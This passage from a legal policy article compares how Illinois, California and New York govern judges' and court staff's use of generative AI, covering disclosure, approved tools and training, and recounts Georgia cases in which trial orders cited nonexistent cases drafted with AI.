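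The comparison also assumes that the judge knows whether a clerk or AI wrote the draft. In the federal rulings from Mississippi and New Jersey, the AI errors came through a clerk and an intern. A judge who doesn't know that AI wrote a draft may give it the light review that a trusted clerk's work would normally deserve.

Litigants can't object to the role AI played in a ruling if they don't know about it. But they have never been entitled to know what a clerk wrote, and on appeal they can challenge the reasons in the order, whoever drafted them. This is a reasonable answer for legal arguments and citations, which anyone can look up. It is less convincing when a fact may have come from outside the record, which is part of the case for telling litigants that AI was used.

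### Who is using AI in Cook County?

In Law360's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* (2026), Judge Nichole Patton of Cook County described colleagues who were receiving filings that appeared to be AI-generated and contained nonexistent facts, mostly from people without lawyers. These judges had no law clerks to review the documents thoroughly. If they used AI to draft their orders, they would also have no clerk to catch its mistakes.

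Patton also said that judges in her circuit had not yet been cleared to use AI tools. She told Law360 that "at this point, we don't know if any of the judges are using AI" or which tools they might be using.

This is surprising, because the state supreme court had authorised judges to use AI at the start of 2025. Patton may have meant that the circuit had not vetted or provided any tools, which is different from general permission. Some judges may also be unaware of the policy or waiting for local instructions. Patton is one of hundreds of judges in the circuit, but she is unlikely to have missed an open discussion of AI, since she had made it the theme of her year as president of the Chicago Bar Association.

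Her colleagues' attitudes could also explain the silence. She said many judges associated AI with hallucinations and cheating, and were proud to say that they didn't use it and read their own cases. A judge who used AI to draft orders would have good reason not to tell them. Patton disagreed with them and compared AI to a law clerk.

McHenry County, northwest of Chicago, took a more open approach before the statewide policy existed. In an October 2024 order, reproduced in the Illinois State Bar Association's *Update on Artificial Intelligence in the Illinois Courts* (2024), Chmiel told the circuit's judges to learn about AI research tools and to take care with "their own use of AI". He did not ask them in the order to report that use, so he may have known no more than Patton about how his judges used AI.

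Without that information, the supreme court can't tell whether judges understand their AI tools, as its policy requires, or whether being held responsible for their rulings has made them careful. A lack of complaints would prove little, because litigants can't complain about AI use they don't know about.

### The Committee on AI

On 24 November 2026, the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced a standing Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The committee will develop safeguards and ethical standards for AI use in the courts, evaluate risks to privacy and security, and recommend "training, oversight, and governance measures". The court expects regular reports. In 2024 the court considered the existing rules sufficient, and it has not said otherwise since, but the committee could propose new ones.

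The committee can only advise on oversight. The announcement gives it no power to inspect judges' use of AI, review rulings or discipline anyone. Complaints about individual judges still go to the Judicial Inquiry Board. The announcement doesn't mention disclosure.

Half of the committee's 18 members are sitting judges, a larger share than on the task force. Goffinet, now retired from the bench, chairs the committee. The vice-chair, Judge Sarah Smith of Madison County, has gone further than the statewide policy in her own courtroom. Her September 2025 order requires lawyers to disclose AI-generated evidence 90 days before trial and to certify that their answers to the other side's requests for information don't rely solely on AI. Patton, whose circuit doesn't know which of its judges use AI, is also a member.

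## California: local court policies and limited disclosure

California tells each court to write its own AI policy, whereas Illinois has one statewide policy for everyone who uses AI in its courts. California also has separate, less strict guidance for judges who use AI in deciding cases. The Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts, adopted both in July 2025. Unlike Illinois, California requires courts to disclose AI use, but only for material that AI wrote entirely, and this duty rarely applies to rulings.

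### Who must follow which text

Before the Judicial Council acted, 38 California courts already used generative AI or planned to, according to Bloomberg Law's *California State Courts Given Model Policy for Generative AI Use* (2025). A task force created by the chief justice in May 2024 published a model policy in February 2025, then proposed making the policy's main requirements a binding rule.

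Rule 10.430, in the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025), required any court that "does not prohibit" generative AI to adopt a policy by 15 December 2025. The rule covers the superior courts (California's trial courts), the Courts of Appeal and the state Supreme Court. A court may still ban AI, limit it to certain tasks or products, or add its own requirements.

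The first draft applied only to courts that permitted AI. Curtis Karnow, a San Francisco judge, pointed out that most courts neither permitted nor prohibited it, so the rule would not have covered them. Karnow wanted the council to drop the whole proposal, since most of it repeated existing duties and he thought training would do more good. The task force kept the rule and extended it to cover those courts.

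A court's policy must cover all AI use by its staff, including research attorneys, but it has to cover judicial officers only for tasks "outside their adjudicative role". Standard 10.80 covers their use of AI in deciding cases. The standard describes what a judge "should" do, and the task force called it discretionary. A research attorney who uses AI on a draft ruling therefore has to follow the court's policy, while the judge who signs the ruling has only the standard's advice and the state's code of judicial ethics.

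Neither text defines "adjudicative role". A subcommittee representing presiding judges and court executives asked for a definition because some judges consider nearly all their work adjudicative, while others count only their decisions in cases. It warned that presiding judges would struggle to enforce the rule without one. The task force declined, partly to avoid conflicts with other rules that use similar terms, and left the question to each judge. A ruling on a motion is clearly adjudicative and a speech to a bar association is not. A standing order on how lawyers must present exhibits could be either, so a judge who preferred the less strict text could probably treat the order as falling under it.

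### Why deciding cases got a standard

The task force gave its reasons in a report to the council, included with the Judicial Council of California's *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2025). It thought the code of judicial ethics and the state Supreme Court's ethics committees, rather than the council, should determine how far judges may use AI in deciding cases. The code requires judges to decide their cases personally and limits which facts they may consider. The task force concluded that these rules "likely prohibit" judges from having AI decide issues or write their opinions.

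The task force also thought that a ban would be hard to write. The Orange County Bar Association had proposed forbidding judges to use generative AI for any task "that may affect the substance of an adjudicative decision". The task force replied that this would rule out research products from established legal publishers, and even some grammar checkers. The objection about grammar checkers is fair, but the one about research is weaker, because the bar association's draft expressly allowed preliminary legal research if the judge verified the results.

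Lamar Baker, a justice on the Court of Appeal, thought the standard would allow an appellate judge to upload the briefs and record to a private AI system, ask it for an opinion, read the result and file it as the court's own. The judge would not have to tell the parties, or apparently even the other judges on the panel. Baker thought that merely publishing such a standard would damage public confidence. He wanted the council to tell judges not to use AI in deciding cases, except perhaps through the research functions of Lexis and Westlaw, or at least to begin with a small and very public pilot.

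The task force answered that the ethics code probably already forbids AI-written opinions. But it was predicting what the ethics committees would say, and it expected their guidance later. Baker replied in the same comment that the guidance and the standard should at least be issued together.

The prediction is also stricter than the usual treatment of law clerks' drafts, since the code requires judges to make the decision themselves but doesn't require them to write the ruling. If a California judge studies the briefs, reaches a decision and then has AI write it up, the rule against delegating the decision might not forbid this, and Standard 10.80 certainly doesn't.

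### What the policies must contain

Apart from disclosure, the rule's requirements and the standard's advice are nearly the same.

Users may not enter confidential, personal identifying or other nonpublic information into a "public" AI system. A system is public if it lets anyone outside the court see the data the court enters or use that data to train AI. A free chatbot that trains on its users' conversations is therefore public, but a version that blocks both outside access and training is not, even if anyone can buy it. Personal identifying information includes the addresses of parties and witnesses, dates of birth, and medical and financial details, so a judge would have to remove a great deal from a typical divorce file before entering it into a public system. An optional clause in the model policy also bars staff from uploading any filed document to a public system, even if anyone could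 read the document at the courthouse.

Each policy must forbid using AI to "unlawfully discriminate against or disparately impact" people because of characteristics such as race, disability or socioeconomic status. Users must also take reasonable steps to remove biased or offensive content. Fortuna Arbitration, whose product is an AI arbitrator, objected that a disparate impact is not always unlawful, and that a model trained on court decisions will reproduce the disparities in them. The task force kept the wording. It conceded that the law already prohibited unlawful discrimination and said it had included the provision mainly to make courts aware of the risk.

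The provision probably won't do much more than that. A judge can delete an offensive phrase from a draft, but finding a disparate impact requires comparing many cases, and neither text assigns anyone to do this.

One commenter wanted users to check their prompts for bias too. The task force pointed out that an attorney researching a discrimination case might have to type the discriminatory language into the research tool.

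Users must take "reasonable steps" to verify AI material and correct any errors in what they use. The first draft required them only to review it, so a clerk could comply without fixing anything. When the task force fixed this, it also dropped a requirement to check that the material was complete, because it wanted a duty whose violations could be identified. This loss matters for rulings because a judge could verify every sentence of an AI summary and still miss a defence it left out.

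Standard 10.80's advice on checking AI material also applies to material that others prepare on the judge's behalf. Judges who never use AI should therefore find out whether their research attorneys do. It is less clear whether the advice covers proposed orders, since lawyers write them on behalf of clients.

Neither text explains which steps are reasonable. San Francisco's superior court asked for guidance on how to tell whether an AI output is a hallucination. The task force said it would consider adding the topic to its frequently asked questions "as time and resources permit".

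### An AI-drafted order, edited and unedited

The first draft of the rule required disclosure when AI output made up a "substantial portion" of a work for the public. Many commenters asked what that meant. Karnow wondered whether it referred to a percentage of the text or to its most important part. The task force narrowed the duty to works whose final version "consists entirely of generative AI outputs" rather than define the phrase. For those works, the court must add a clear label or statement that names the system and describes how it was used. Judges deciding cases "should consider whether to disclose" their use of AI in creating content for the public.

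Suppose a tenant asks a judge to set aside an eviction judgment. The judge decides to refuse and has an AI program write a four-page order. The judge might then correct two dates, rewrite a paragraph and sign, or sign the program's text unchanged. The table shows what California requires in each case, and what happens if a research attorney used the program or the judge used it for something other than a ruling.

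| Who used AI, and for what | A person edited the text | Nobody edited the text |
|---|---|---|
| The judge, to draft the order | No duty to disclose, but the judge should consider it | No duty to disclose, but the judge should consider it |
| A research attorney, to draft the order | No duty to disclose, but the judge should consider it | Disclosure seems mandatory for the attorney but optional for the judge |
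| The judge, to write a public notice about courtroom hours | No duty to disclose | The court must label the notice |

The judge can therefore send the tenant a four-page order of unedited AI text without disclosing that AI wrote it, but has to label an unedited AI notice about courtroom hours. The order might violate the ethics code, if the task force read the code correctly, but that wouldn't help a tenant who didn't know AI wrote the order.

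The research attorney's unedited draft is the hardest case. Staff must follow the court's policy in all their work, so the duty to disclose seems to apply. But the judge issues the order, and disclosure is optional for judges. Rebecca Delfino, a law professor at Loyola in Los Angeles, raised a similar problem with the task force's first draft, and added that the judge might not know the attorney had used AI. The task force acknowledged the difficulty. It expected the narrower trigger to make such conflicts less common, which is correct because few rulings will go out unedited.

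For the same reason, the disclosure duty will rarely apply to rulings. The task force said the duty was aimed at content that no person has "created or edited", but didn't say how much editing is enough. Under a literal reading, correcting one date in the four-page order would remove the duty. A local court could close this gap for its staff by requiring broader disclosure, which the rule allows.

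### Comments on stronger disclosure

Twelve of the 19 people and organisations that commented on the proposal wanted changes to its disclosure provisions, and they disagreed about the direction.

Delfino argued that the priorities in the two texts were backwards because disclosure was optional when a judge was resolving a dispute, which is when the public most needs to know about AI. She proposed a single mandatory disclosure duty for judges and staff. It would apply if AI produced more than 20% of a document, materially influenced its reasoning, or materially informed a decision without any of its text appearing in the ruling. The union SEIU California and the advocacy group TechEquity similarly called the difference between judges and staff a "double standard". The Orange County Bar Association wanted judges to disclose any material influence and to certify in the ruling that they had verified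 the AI content.

Delfino's 20% test would be awkward to apply to a draft that three people had revised. Her material influence test has the same problem as the distinction in *Loomis* between relying on a risk score and considering it, because a judge may not know what determined the decision. But unlike the adopted rule, both tests would clearly cover the tenant's order, whether or not it was edited.

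The Los Angeles Superior Court said that mandatory disclosure could impose a burden "without meaningfully enhancing public trust or accountability" if staff had already checked the material. David Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, worried that an AI label would make people distrust accurate self-help leaflets. San Francisco's superior court said its judicial leadership was "a bit concerned" about judges having to notify parties of any AI use. It also pointed out that a court can't disclose AI use it hasn't tracked, since text passes through many drafts and staff reuse it.

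The task force mostly sided with the opponents. It thought a broad duty to disclose AI use would cover uses, such as legal research, where a label would be a poor guide to the quality of the work. It also thought such labels might cause "unjustified mistrust" and discourage staff from using helpful tools. It promised to revisit disclosure once it knew more about how courts were using AI.

These are good reasons not to label every email and leaflet, and most of the opponents' examples were similar routine communications. The Los Angeles court cited a message for a bar publication and everyday correspondence, and Placer County's court cited a template for answering citizens' complaints. A ruling is different because it binds someone who may want to challenge it. The task force left disclosure in rulings optional because it thought the ethics code should govern judges' use of AI in deciding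 cases. It didn't argue that litigants have less need to know about AI use than readers of leaflets do.

As with filings in Illinois, a label would not show which citation was false. The Orange County Bar Association warned that a model could introduce facts from outside the record, and a label might help more with those. The tenant can compare the order with the record either way, but she has more reason to if she knows a program wrote it.

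The bar association also asked for penalties for judges who improperly relied on AI, and suggested that violations be considered on appeal or in disciplinary proceedings. The task force replied that remedies on appeal were outside its remit, and neither text contains a penalty. California's appeal courts have had to decide for themselves how to handle invented cases.

### Santa Barbara and Santa Clara

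Sawicki's (2026) investigation, *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules*, found that most of California's 58 superior courts had decided to allow generative AI by March 2026. The rule lets courts set different requirements, and two local texts show how unevenly these can apply to court users and judges.

Like the state rule, the Santa Barbara Superior Court's 2025 policy covers AI use by staff for any purpose and by judicial officers for tasks outside their adjudicative role. Litigants therefore can't learn from it how local judges may use AI in their rulings. The policy also warns that ordinary software now has AI features, such as the "AI Assistant" in Adobe Acrobat and the "AI Overview" in Google search. A clerk who asks Acrobat to summarise a sealed psychiatric report may not realise that this enters the report into an AI system.

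A local rule of the Santa Clara Superior Court requires people who file documents to review any AI material in them and take reasonable steps to correct it. By filing the material, they certify that it is accurate. They must also disclose AI use in *ex parte* material, which supports a request that one side makes to the judge with little or no notice to the other. Requiring disclosure there is sensible because the opponent, who would normally check citations, may not have time to do so or may not know about the request.

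The disclosure duty covers text, recordings and images made with "Machine Learning or Artificial Intelligence tools", a much broader category than generative AI. A tenant in Santa Clara who used a chatbot to write an emergency request to delay an eviction would have to disclose it. State rules would not require the judge to disclose that AI had drafted the order denying the request. Yet the tenant would have no more chance to check the order in advance than the landlord had to check the request.

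### Choosing and buying the tools

California has no statewide list of approved tools. The task force thought any list would include some unsuitable products, omit some good ones and soon go out of date. The model policy includes an optional clause that lets staff use a public AI system only if the court has approved it.

The state has some influence over courts' AI tools through funding. Minutes from the Judicial Council of California show that in April 2025 its technology committee considered 149 requests from 40 courts for modernisation funding. The committee recommended 124 projects and held back another 20 that involved AI so that its chair could check whether they fitted the task force's work. The council can therefore examine a tool before a court buys it with state funds, but not a chatbot that a judge pays for personally.

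Several commenters wanted courts to test AI products before adopting them. Delfino proposed that courts evaluate a tool's reliability, security and compliance with privacy law before buying it. SEIU California and TechEquity wanted tests for each intended use, followed by continued monitoring. The task force said these ideas went beyond the current proposal but that it might consider them later.

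Justin Howe, who works in information security for the Judicial Council, asked for courts to disclose each model's rate of false results. He pointed out that a model that is wrong 10% of the time needs different handling from one that is wrong 0.01% of the time. The task force rejected the request because it would prevent courts from using most generative AI systems, including those from "trusted legal research providers".

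If that is right, courts are buying tools without knowing how often they fail. A judge who must take reasonable steps to verify answers would check them very differently if one in ten were wrong than if one in ten thousand were. Fortuna cited a 2024 study by Stanford researchers in which AI research tools from Lexis and Westlaw gave false information in 17% and 33% of their answers, respectively. Those figures are too old to describe current products, but they suggest that a publisher's reputation is not enough to show that its tool is reliable.

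The Los Angeles Superior Court has taken testing more seriously. Engstrom told the task force that the court and Stanford were developing an AI assistant to check requests for default judgments, the task that law students performed with AI help in the experiment by Worledge and colleagues. Court clerks and research attorneys could accept or reject its recommendations before entering a judgment or sending the case to a judicial officer. Engstrom asked what records a court would need to show that such a tool was accurate, and the task force again said it would consider the question as time allowed.

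Under Rule 10.430, a system that the court creates or manages is not public, so staff could give it confidential records. They would have to take reasonable steps to verify its output, but they would not have to tell the defendant that they used it if a person wrote or edited the final judgment. Disclosure might not help much, since defendants who never answered the lawsuit are unlikely to check the judgment for errors. These defendants depend on court staff being willing to reject the system's recommendation when it is wrong.

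## New York: approved tools and compulsory training

In New York, the court system's central administration chooses the AI tools for every judge and court employee in the state, while California leaves the choice to each court. New York's judges and court employees must also take a course on generative AI before using it for court work. Both New York rules come from an interim policy that Joseph Zayas, the state's chief administrative judge, announced on 10 October 2025. They are meant to prevent errors before a judge signs anything, whereas appeals and complaints can only come afterwards.

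The New York State Unified Court System's announcement, *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025), called the policy "first-of-its-kind". This overstates its novelty, since at least four other states had adopted similar guidelines, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *New York Courts Set AI Use Rules for Judges and Staff* (2025). Unlike New York, however, neither Illinois nor California has a statewide list of approved tools. An advisory committee of more than 40 judges, lawyers, academics and officials drafted the policy and explained its reasoning in the court system's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025), released in January 2026.

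### Every judge, on any device

The New York State Unified Court System's *Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies to everything that judges and employees do on a court-owned device, and to court work on any other device. A judge who drafts an order at home on her own laptop therefore has to follow it. Unlike California's rule, the policy has no exception for deciding cases.

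The policy may not cover student interns, who work in many chambers but are not necessarily employees. The federal judge in New Jersey who withdrew a ruling said that his intern had used ChatGPT without authorisation, according to Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026). New York's conduct rules require judges to supervise anyone under their direction and control, so a judge would still be responsible for an intern the policy did not cover.

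Under the policy, judges "bear the ultimate responsibility" for their opinions and orders, and may not delegate their decisions to "any other person or entity". The policy bases this on two conduct rules, one on public confidence and one requiring judges to dispose of cases "promptly, efficiently and fairly". The second is an odd basis for a ban on delegation, because delegating decisions to software would speed cases up.

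### The courses

All judges and employees with computer access must complete initial and continuing training, even if they do not plan to use AI. This is sensible, because a judge who avoids AI may still sign drafts from a clerk who uses it. It is also unusual, since few respondents to the Thomson Reuters Institute's 2026 survey said their court required AI training.

According to Lebovits, two of the three required courses introduce AI and generative AI, and the third, "AI and Sensitive Info Don't Mix", covers confidentiality. Three optional modules explain the court system's approved chatbot and how to write prompts for it.

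Judging by their titles, New York's compulsory courses are closer to general technology training than to training in a particular tool. That may be the wrong emphasis, because in the experiment with Pakistani judges, tool-specific training was better than a general technology course at steering them away from questions likely to produce invented legal authority.

### What is on the list

The court system's technology division decides which products judges and staff may use. Its first list, from October 2025, let most users choose between the free version of ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which runs inside the court system's own Microsoft account. More than 200 judges and employees tried Copilot Chat in a two-month pilot. The committee reported that the vast majority of early feedback was positive, although this doesn't show that the tool's answers were right. The committee also suggested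 that the court system might no longer need ChatGPT.

By May 2026 the court system had removed ChatGPT from its list of approved tools and blocked it on court devices, according to Lebovits. Copilot Chat is available and is, in practice, the only tool on the list that a judge can use for help with a ruling. Azure AI Services, a Microsoft toolkit for building software, is also available. Microsoft 365 Copilot, a paid product that can draw on a user's emails and documents, is approved but unavailable. The list also includes GitHub Copilot for programmers and Trados Studio for translators.

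Nearly everything on the list comes from Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub. A Microsoft lawyer sits on the advisory committee, but he was not on the subcommittee that drafted the policy, and the committee does not approve products.

ChatGPT was dropped because of confidentiality concerns. Under the policy, users must assume that anything they type into a public chatbot will immediately become public. They may not enter party names, docket numbers, addresses or dates of birth. They also may not upload any document filed in court, even a public one, because a judge might seal it later. A New York judge could therefore have asked ChatGPT a general question about eviction law, but could not have uploaded the tenant's papers. The policy allows such uploads to Copilot Chat, which does not learn from what users enter. In California's model policy, the ban on uploading court filings is optional.

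Blocking ChatGPT probably did little to improve accuracy, since the October list described both chatbots as using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Under the policy, approval means that a product is "safe to use from a technological standpoint", but not that it suits a particular task. Judges may forbid their staff to use an approved product for some tasks.

The policy also warns that general-purpose AI programs, whether public or private, are "not suitable for legal writing and legal research". Copilot Chat, the one approved chatbot, is a general-purpose program, so the policy warns New York judges against using it for the work closest to a ruling. The AI research products from Lexis and Westlaw are not on the approved list. Lebovits notes that judges who teach at law schools get these products free for academic work but may not use them on a case, even if they pay for them personally.

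In summer 2024, nearly 100 judges, court attorneys, law clerks and librarians tested four such products for the court system. Most supported buying the Lexis and Westlaw products, which sometimes gave wrong results, because they thought the time saved would probably outweigh the time spent on corrections. The Lexis product then passed a security review, but the Westlaw product failed. In August 2026 Lebovits wrote that the court system was still reviewing both, although the Westlaw product had been available to the entire federal judiciary since April 2025.

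The 2024 Stanford study gave some reason for caution. It found false information in both publishers' answers and rated only 65% of the Lexis answers and 42% of the Westlaw answers as accurate. But the products have changed since then, and keeping them off the approved list may lead judges to put their legal questions to Copilot Chat instead.

It is also unclear how the list applies to AI built into ordinary software. Google puts an AI-written answer above its search results, and Lebovits asks whether a simple search now counts as prohibited use of a public AI tool.

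### The committee's advice to judges

The New York State Unified Court System's committee knew that "a significant number" of people, including judges and court staff, were already using AI, but it gave no figures. The committee's most detailed advice on judges' own use of AI is in an appendix to its report. Judges may use approved tools to help draft or edit opinions, which is hard to reconcile with the policy's warning about legal writing. They may not use generative AI to investigate facts or supplement the evidence.

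New York's advice on checking AI output is better than anything in the Illinois or California texts. Judges and staff may not rely on an AI tool to confirm that a case exists, or that a quotation is accurate and in context. This rules out the mistake the lawyer made in *Mata v. Avianca*.

These are recommendations, however, and the committee has no power to set ethical standards. That power belongs to the court system's leaders and a separate judicial ethics committee, which had not yet issued a formal opinion on AI.

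The report's subcommittee on bias worried that if a tool removed bias from a decision, the person supervising it might put the bias back. It suggested that overriding an AI recommendation could trigger a structured review. Judges might then have to justify departing from the tool's recommendation, whereas *Loomis* requires Wisconsin judges to give reasons for a sentence that do not depend on the risk score. The review might improve decisions if the tool were better than most judges, as in the bail study by Angelova and colleagues. With a tool as weak as Dane County's, it would probably make them worse, because judges would have a reason to follow bad advice.

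### Part 161: certification for filers

The committee also found that courts around the country had taken four approaches to lawyers and parties using AI in filings: banning it, requiring disclosure, requiring a special certification that somebody had checked the output, or only warning people about the risks. It recommended a warning, combined with the certification that every filer already makes by signing.

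The committee argued against disclosure because a court can punish whoever signs a brief containing an invented case, whether or not AI was involved, and it doesn't matter how a lawyer drafted an accurate brief. It thought a label would only make judges sceptical of papers that the filer had properly checked. A judge who finds a suspicious citation can still ask whether AI was used.

The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) sets out a statewide policy that courts should neither prohibit AI in filings nor require filers to disclose it. The court system adopted this policy as Part 161 of its rules, which took effect on 1 June 2026. Individual judges may adopt their own rules, but the order encourages them to use a model rule, under which anyone who uses AI must "independently ensure" that the paper contains no fabricated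 or fictitious material, and certifies this by signing. A misattributed citation refers to a real case, so the new certification doesn't clearly cover it, although the older ban on false statements and frivolous arguments might.

The draft of Part 161 applied only to generative AI. The final version applies to systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" and leaves out the draft's reference to generating content. The final wording presumably covers language models, which predict text, but it also covers a lot of software that doesn't fabricate cases.

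Several judges have kept or adopted disclosure rules anyway. Justice Aaron Maslow in Brooklyn requires every motion to state whether generative AI was used and, if so, which tool produced which passages. A bill described in Fox Rothschild's *AI in New York Litigation* would go further by requiring every AI-assisted civil filing to include an affidavit that discloses the use of generative AI and certifies that a person verified the output.

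New York's requirements for the two groups differ in almost every respect:

| | Lawyers and parties | Judges and court staff |
|---|---|---|
| Training before using AI | Not required by Part 161 | Compulsory |
| Choice of tools | Any | Approved list only |
| Checking | Must ensure there are no fabricated cases, under the model rule | Must thoroughly review and correct AI output |
| Disclosure | Not required statewide, but some judges require it | Not required |
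| Effect of signing | Certifies that the paper contains no false factual statements or frivolous arguments | Makes the order binding, with no certification |
| Penalty for an invented case | Fines and other sanctions | None stated in the policy |

New York's court system regulates how judges use AI before they sign a ruling, while it mostly doesn't intervene in filers' use until a problem arises. This makes some sense, because the court system employs its staff and supplies their software, but it can hardly choose software for every tenant and law firm in the state.

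The committee's argument against disclosure is much weaker for rulings because it depends on the threat of sanctions. In *Julien v. Arthur* (2026), a New York appeals court fined a litigant without a lawyer $250 for citing one nonexistent case. The rule behind that fine applies only to lawyers and parties, so a judge who copied the same case into an order could not be fined under it. But a new Senate bill, S10741, would treat invented authority in an order as misconduct. Courts don't always sanction filers either. In August 2026, Lebovits himself assumed that a lawyer had filed a brief with one quotation fabricated by AI, but decided not to impose a sanction.

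### An invented case from an approved tool

Suppose a judge in Queens has finished her compulsory training. She uploads the papers from an eviction case to Copilot Chat and asks for a draft order denying the tenant's motion. The draft cites a case that does not exist, even though she has followed the rules on training, tools and confidentiality. The only remaining safeguard is the rule that she must review the draft. Illinois has the same rule, but no list of approved tools or compulsory training.

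The judge's training should make her more likely to look the case up, since she knows that chatbots invent cases. She may be less careful if a clerk wrote the draft with Copilot Chat, because the policy doesn't require the clerk to tell her. An official list could also make people trust a product too much. The policy's warning about what approval means would help if they remember it.

When the policy came out, the court system did not immediately answer Reuters's question about how it would monitor compliance, PYMNTS reported. That alone proves little, but two months later the committee's report listed monitoring of AI use by court personnel among the matters to consider in the coming year, including whether the court system "can and should" do it at all. The policy therefore seems to have started without any way to check whether judges were reviewing their drafts.

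### Who can read a judge's prompts?

The court system has records it could use for monitoring. Lebovits explains that Microsoft keeps logs of Copilot Chat prompts and answers for audits and legal searches, and that it may also store uploaded files. Judges can also use the chatbot on their own devices by signing in with a court account. The committee wrote that Copilot Chat carries "virtually no risk" of leaks to the public. Ordinary users can't see one another's conversations, but authorised administrators and compliance staff may be able to. The Office of Court Administration, which runs the court system, may retrieve conversations for compliance, disciplinary, litigation or record-keeping purposes.

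These logs could show whether a fact from outside the record came from the judge's question or from the model. Pennsylvania's ethics board recommends that chambers track their AI use, while New York's software does so automatically. But the logs don't include what a judge asks another chatbot on a personal phone, and people who break the rules are the least likely to use a tool that records what they do.

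Administrators' access to the Copilot Chat logs also creates a problem for judicial independence. A judge might ask Copilot Chat for the strongest argument against the ruling she plans to make, which is a good use of the tool, but she may not want the office that runs the courts to read her doubts about a pending case. The October 2025 policy doesn't mention the logs, so it doesn't limit who may open them or require anyone to tell the judge. If judges see Copilot Chat as surveillance, some will probably stop testing their rulings this way, or will do it on their phones instead.

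A litigant would find it very hard to get the log. Neither the policy nor Part 161 gives the parties a right to see it, and an appeals court normally considers only the record of the case, which would not include a judge's prompts. Courts have traditionally protected judges' deliberations from questioning by the parties. They may protect AI prompts even when a litigant wrote them. In *Assini v. Hayward* (2026), a New York trial court quashed a subpoena for prompts that a person without a lawyer had written to prepare for litigation. New York's freedom of information law covers the Office of Court Administration but not the courts. A litigant could ask the office for the log, but it would probably refuse to release a judge's working notes.

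A complaint to the State Commission on Judicial Conduct seems more promising, because Lebovits expects the office could retrieve prompts for disciplinary purposes. But a litigant needs a reason to complain, and if the judge doesn't disclose using AI, the only sign of it may be an invented case in the order.

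## Georgia: trial orders with invented cases

New York's approved list covers the AI tools a judge's chambers can use, but not those a lawyer uses to write a proposed order. In two Georgia cases, a trial judge signed an order, apparently drafted by the winning side's lawyer, that cited nonexistent decisions. Appeals courts cancelled both orders, penalised both lawyers and sent the cases back to the trial courts with instructions. In the second case, the appeals court also gave general advice to judges.

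### Shahid v. Esaam: two invented cases in a divorce

Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce in April 2022. His wife, Nimat Shahid, said she had moved to Texas after they separated. He served her by publication, publishing a notice instead of having the papers delivered to her. The court granted the divorce that July. In October 2023, Shahid asked it to reopen the case, arguing that Esaam had not tried hard enough to find her. After a hearing, the judge refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases.

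According to the order, Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, prepared it. Her earlier response to Shahid's petition cited seven cases, none of which appears to exist, and the order cited two of them. A judge or clerk who looked up any one of the seven would have found the problem before the ruling.

Shahid's side spotted the two cases and told the Georgia Court of Appeals about them. Lynch's brief didn't address this. Of its 15 citations, seven were to fictitious cases and four were to real cases unrelated to the argument. It cited one of the fictitious cases to support a request for legal fees for the appeal.

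Watkins (2025) wrote the court's opinion in *Shahid v. Esaam*. The court imposed a $2,500 penalty on Lynch, the maximum allowed, and ordered her to pay it to Shahid. Watkins suspected AI but could only speculate, and he made no finding about "who (or what)" had put the fictitious cases in the order. He noted that 73% of the brief's citations were bogus, close to the error rate researchers had measured when they asked older chatbots about court rulings. That comparison is weak evidence because the tasks were different, but it is hard to think of another likely explanation for so many invented cases.

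The fake citations may have helped Shahid. She had not supplied a transcript of the hearing, and without one, a Georgia appeals court normally presumes that the trial judge got the evidence right. Watkins held that the two nonexistent cases rebutted this presumption and made meaningful review of the order impossible, so the court vacated it and ordered a new hearing. The court might well have upheld an order that cited real cases, even a poorly reasoned one.

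The court vacated only the refusal to reopen the case, so the divorce stood and Shahid had to argue her petition again. Schlegel's *Judges Using AI Wrongly Is Not Just a Problem* incorrectly described the decision as reversing a divorce decree. Still, the case went further than most earlier ones. Akron Legal News (2025) relayed a comment by Joe Patrice, an editor at Above the Law, that lawyers and judges had previously caught such errors before they did any real harm.

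### Payne v. State: a murder case

In May 2019 Hannah Payne saw Kenneth Herring hit another vehicle and drive on. She followed him for about a mile, although a 911 dispatcher had told her to stay where she was, and shot him dead in a confrontation. A jury convicted her of murder in 2023, and she is serving life plus 13 years. She asked for a new trial, saying her lawyer should have argued that she was making a citizen's arrest or protecting other people.

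Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney in Clayton County, opposed the request. She used AI software to draft the state's briefs and a proposed order denying the new trial. *Appellant’s Motion for Direct Supplemental Production* (Fleischman and Steel, 2026), filed by Payne's lawyers, states that Leslie emailed the proposed order to the trial court and its staff attorney, who acknowledged receiving it. Judge Jewel Scott denied the motion on 12 September 2025 in an order that Leslie had largely written.

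The court seems to have edited the proposed order before signing it. Law&Crime's *'Citations to cases that don't exist'* compared the two documents and found that the proposed order had 37 pages and the signed one 33, but both contained the same number of citations. Formatting could explain some of the difference in length. If it doesn't explain all of it, somebody shortened the draft without noticing that several of its cases were fake.

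Payne appealed to the Georgia Supreme Court, which heard arguments on 18 March 2026. After both sides had finished, Chief Justice Nels Peterson told Leslie that Scott's order cited at least five cases that did not exist and at least five more that did not support the point, including three made-up quotations. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Chief justice presses Clayton prosecutor about citing cases that don’t exist* (2026) reports that when he asked whether the state had prepared these citations, she said, "No, your honor. I do not believe so." She added that she had prepared an order but that it "was revised," which suggested that the errors had come from the judge's chambers. Peterson replied that the nonexistent cases were also in the state's own brief opposing a new trial.

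Payne's lawyer, Andrew Fleischman, had also missed the invented cases. He apologised to the justices and admitted, "I sometimes don't read all the cases cited in my opponent's brief", which is probably true of many lawyers.

Two days later the court ordered the state to explain nine citations in Scott's order. In an affidavit reported by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, Leslie said she had used AI for "expanded legal research" and had not independently verified the cases it produced. She also identified twelve more bad citations in her trial court briefs and withdrew nine authorities from her brief to the Supreme Court.

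Her corrections were also incomplete. She listed one of the twelve as a case that did not support her argument, but the justices could not find the case. They also found another misattributed citation in her trial court briefs that she had not listed. Both citations were in Scott's order, which brings the order's total to at least eleven.

### The sanctions and the partial dissent

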